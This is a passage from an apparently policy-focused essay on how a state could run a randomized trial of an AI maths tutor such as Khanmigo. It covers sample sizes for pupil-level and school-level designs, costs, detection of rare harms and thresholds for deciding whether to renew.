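That is about 51,000 pupils per group, from 510 schools. Few states could manage this, but they can reduce the number greatly by adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores. Suppose those scores predict 80% of the differences between schools and half of the differences between pupils at the same school. The factor then falls to

*100 × 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 3.4*

and the trial needs about 11,000 pupils per group, from 110 schools.

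| Design | Pupils needed per group |
|---|---|
| Individual pupils | 3,200 |
| Individual pupils, with a significance threshold of 0.005 | 5,400 |
| Individual pupils, if 0.07 SD is the effect on users and only half use the tutor | 12,800 |
| Whole schools, without adjustment | 51,000 |
| Whole schools, adjusted for earlier scores | 11,000 |

The assumptions about schools are plausible but invented, so a state should replace them with figures from its own test records. It could also follow the Tennessee trial and assign year groups within each school, which cancels out many of the differences between schools.

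These numbers are large for researchers but manageable for a state that is already buying licences. If Arizona had randomly picked 110 schools, with 11,000 pupils in total, to start a year later, the comparison group would have equalled only 6.5% of the 170,000 pupils who now use Khanmigo. At Khan Academy's price of about $15 a pupil, the delay would also have saved about $165,000 in the first year. Maryland's 4,350 licences would be enough for a trial that randomly assigns individual pupils, if the state compared the pupils who received them with an equal number who did not.

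The state could choose half the schools by lottery in spring, have them start using the tutor in September, and test pupils at all the schools the following spring. Its regular maths test would be suitable if no one uses AI during it, and would cost less and miss fewer pupils than a separate test. A second test some months later would show whether any gain lasts, but only if the other schools still have not started using the tutor.

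Even this trial would leave some questions open. Detecting a 0.07 SD difference in gains between two halves of the pupils, such as those with high and low starting scores, takes about four times as many pupils as measuring the average gain. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of 3,200 pupils comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,070, or about 160 cases among 170,000 pupils. The state therefore needs a way for schools to report incidents both during and after the trial.

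Before seeing the results, the state should also decide how large a gain would justify the tutor's price and the lesson time it takes up. Suppose it settles on 0.02 SD. A trial of the planned size would give an interval of about 0.05 SD on either side of its estimate. If the estimate is 0.04 SD, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09. The result is not statistically significant, but the best guess is still that the gain is large enough, and renewing for another year while collecting more data would be reasonable. If the estimate is zero, the interval excludes the 0.07 SD the state hoped for, and the state should let the contract end.
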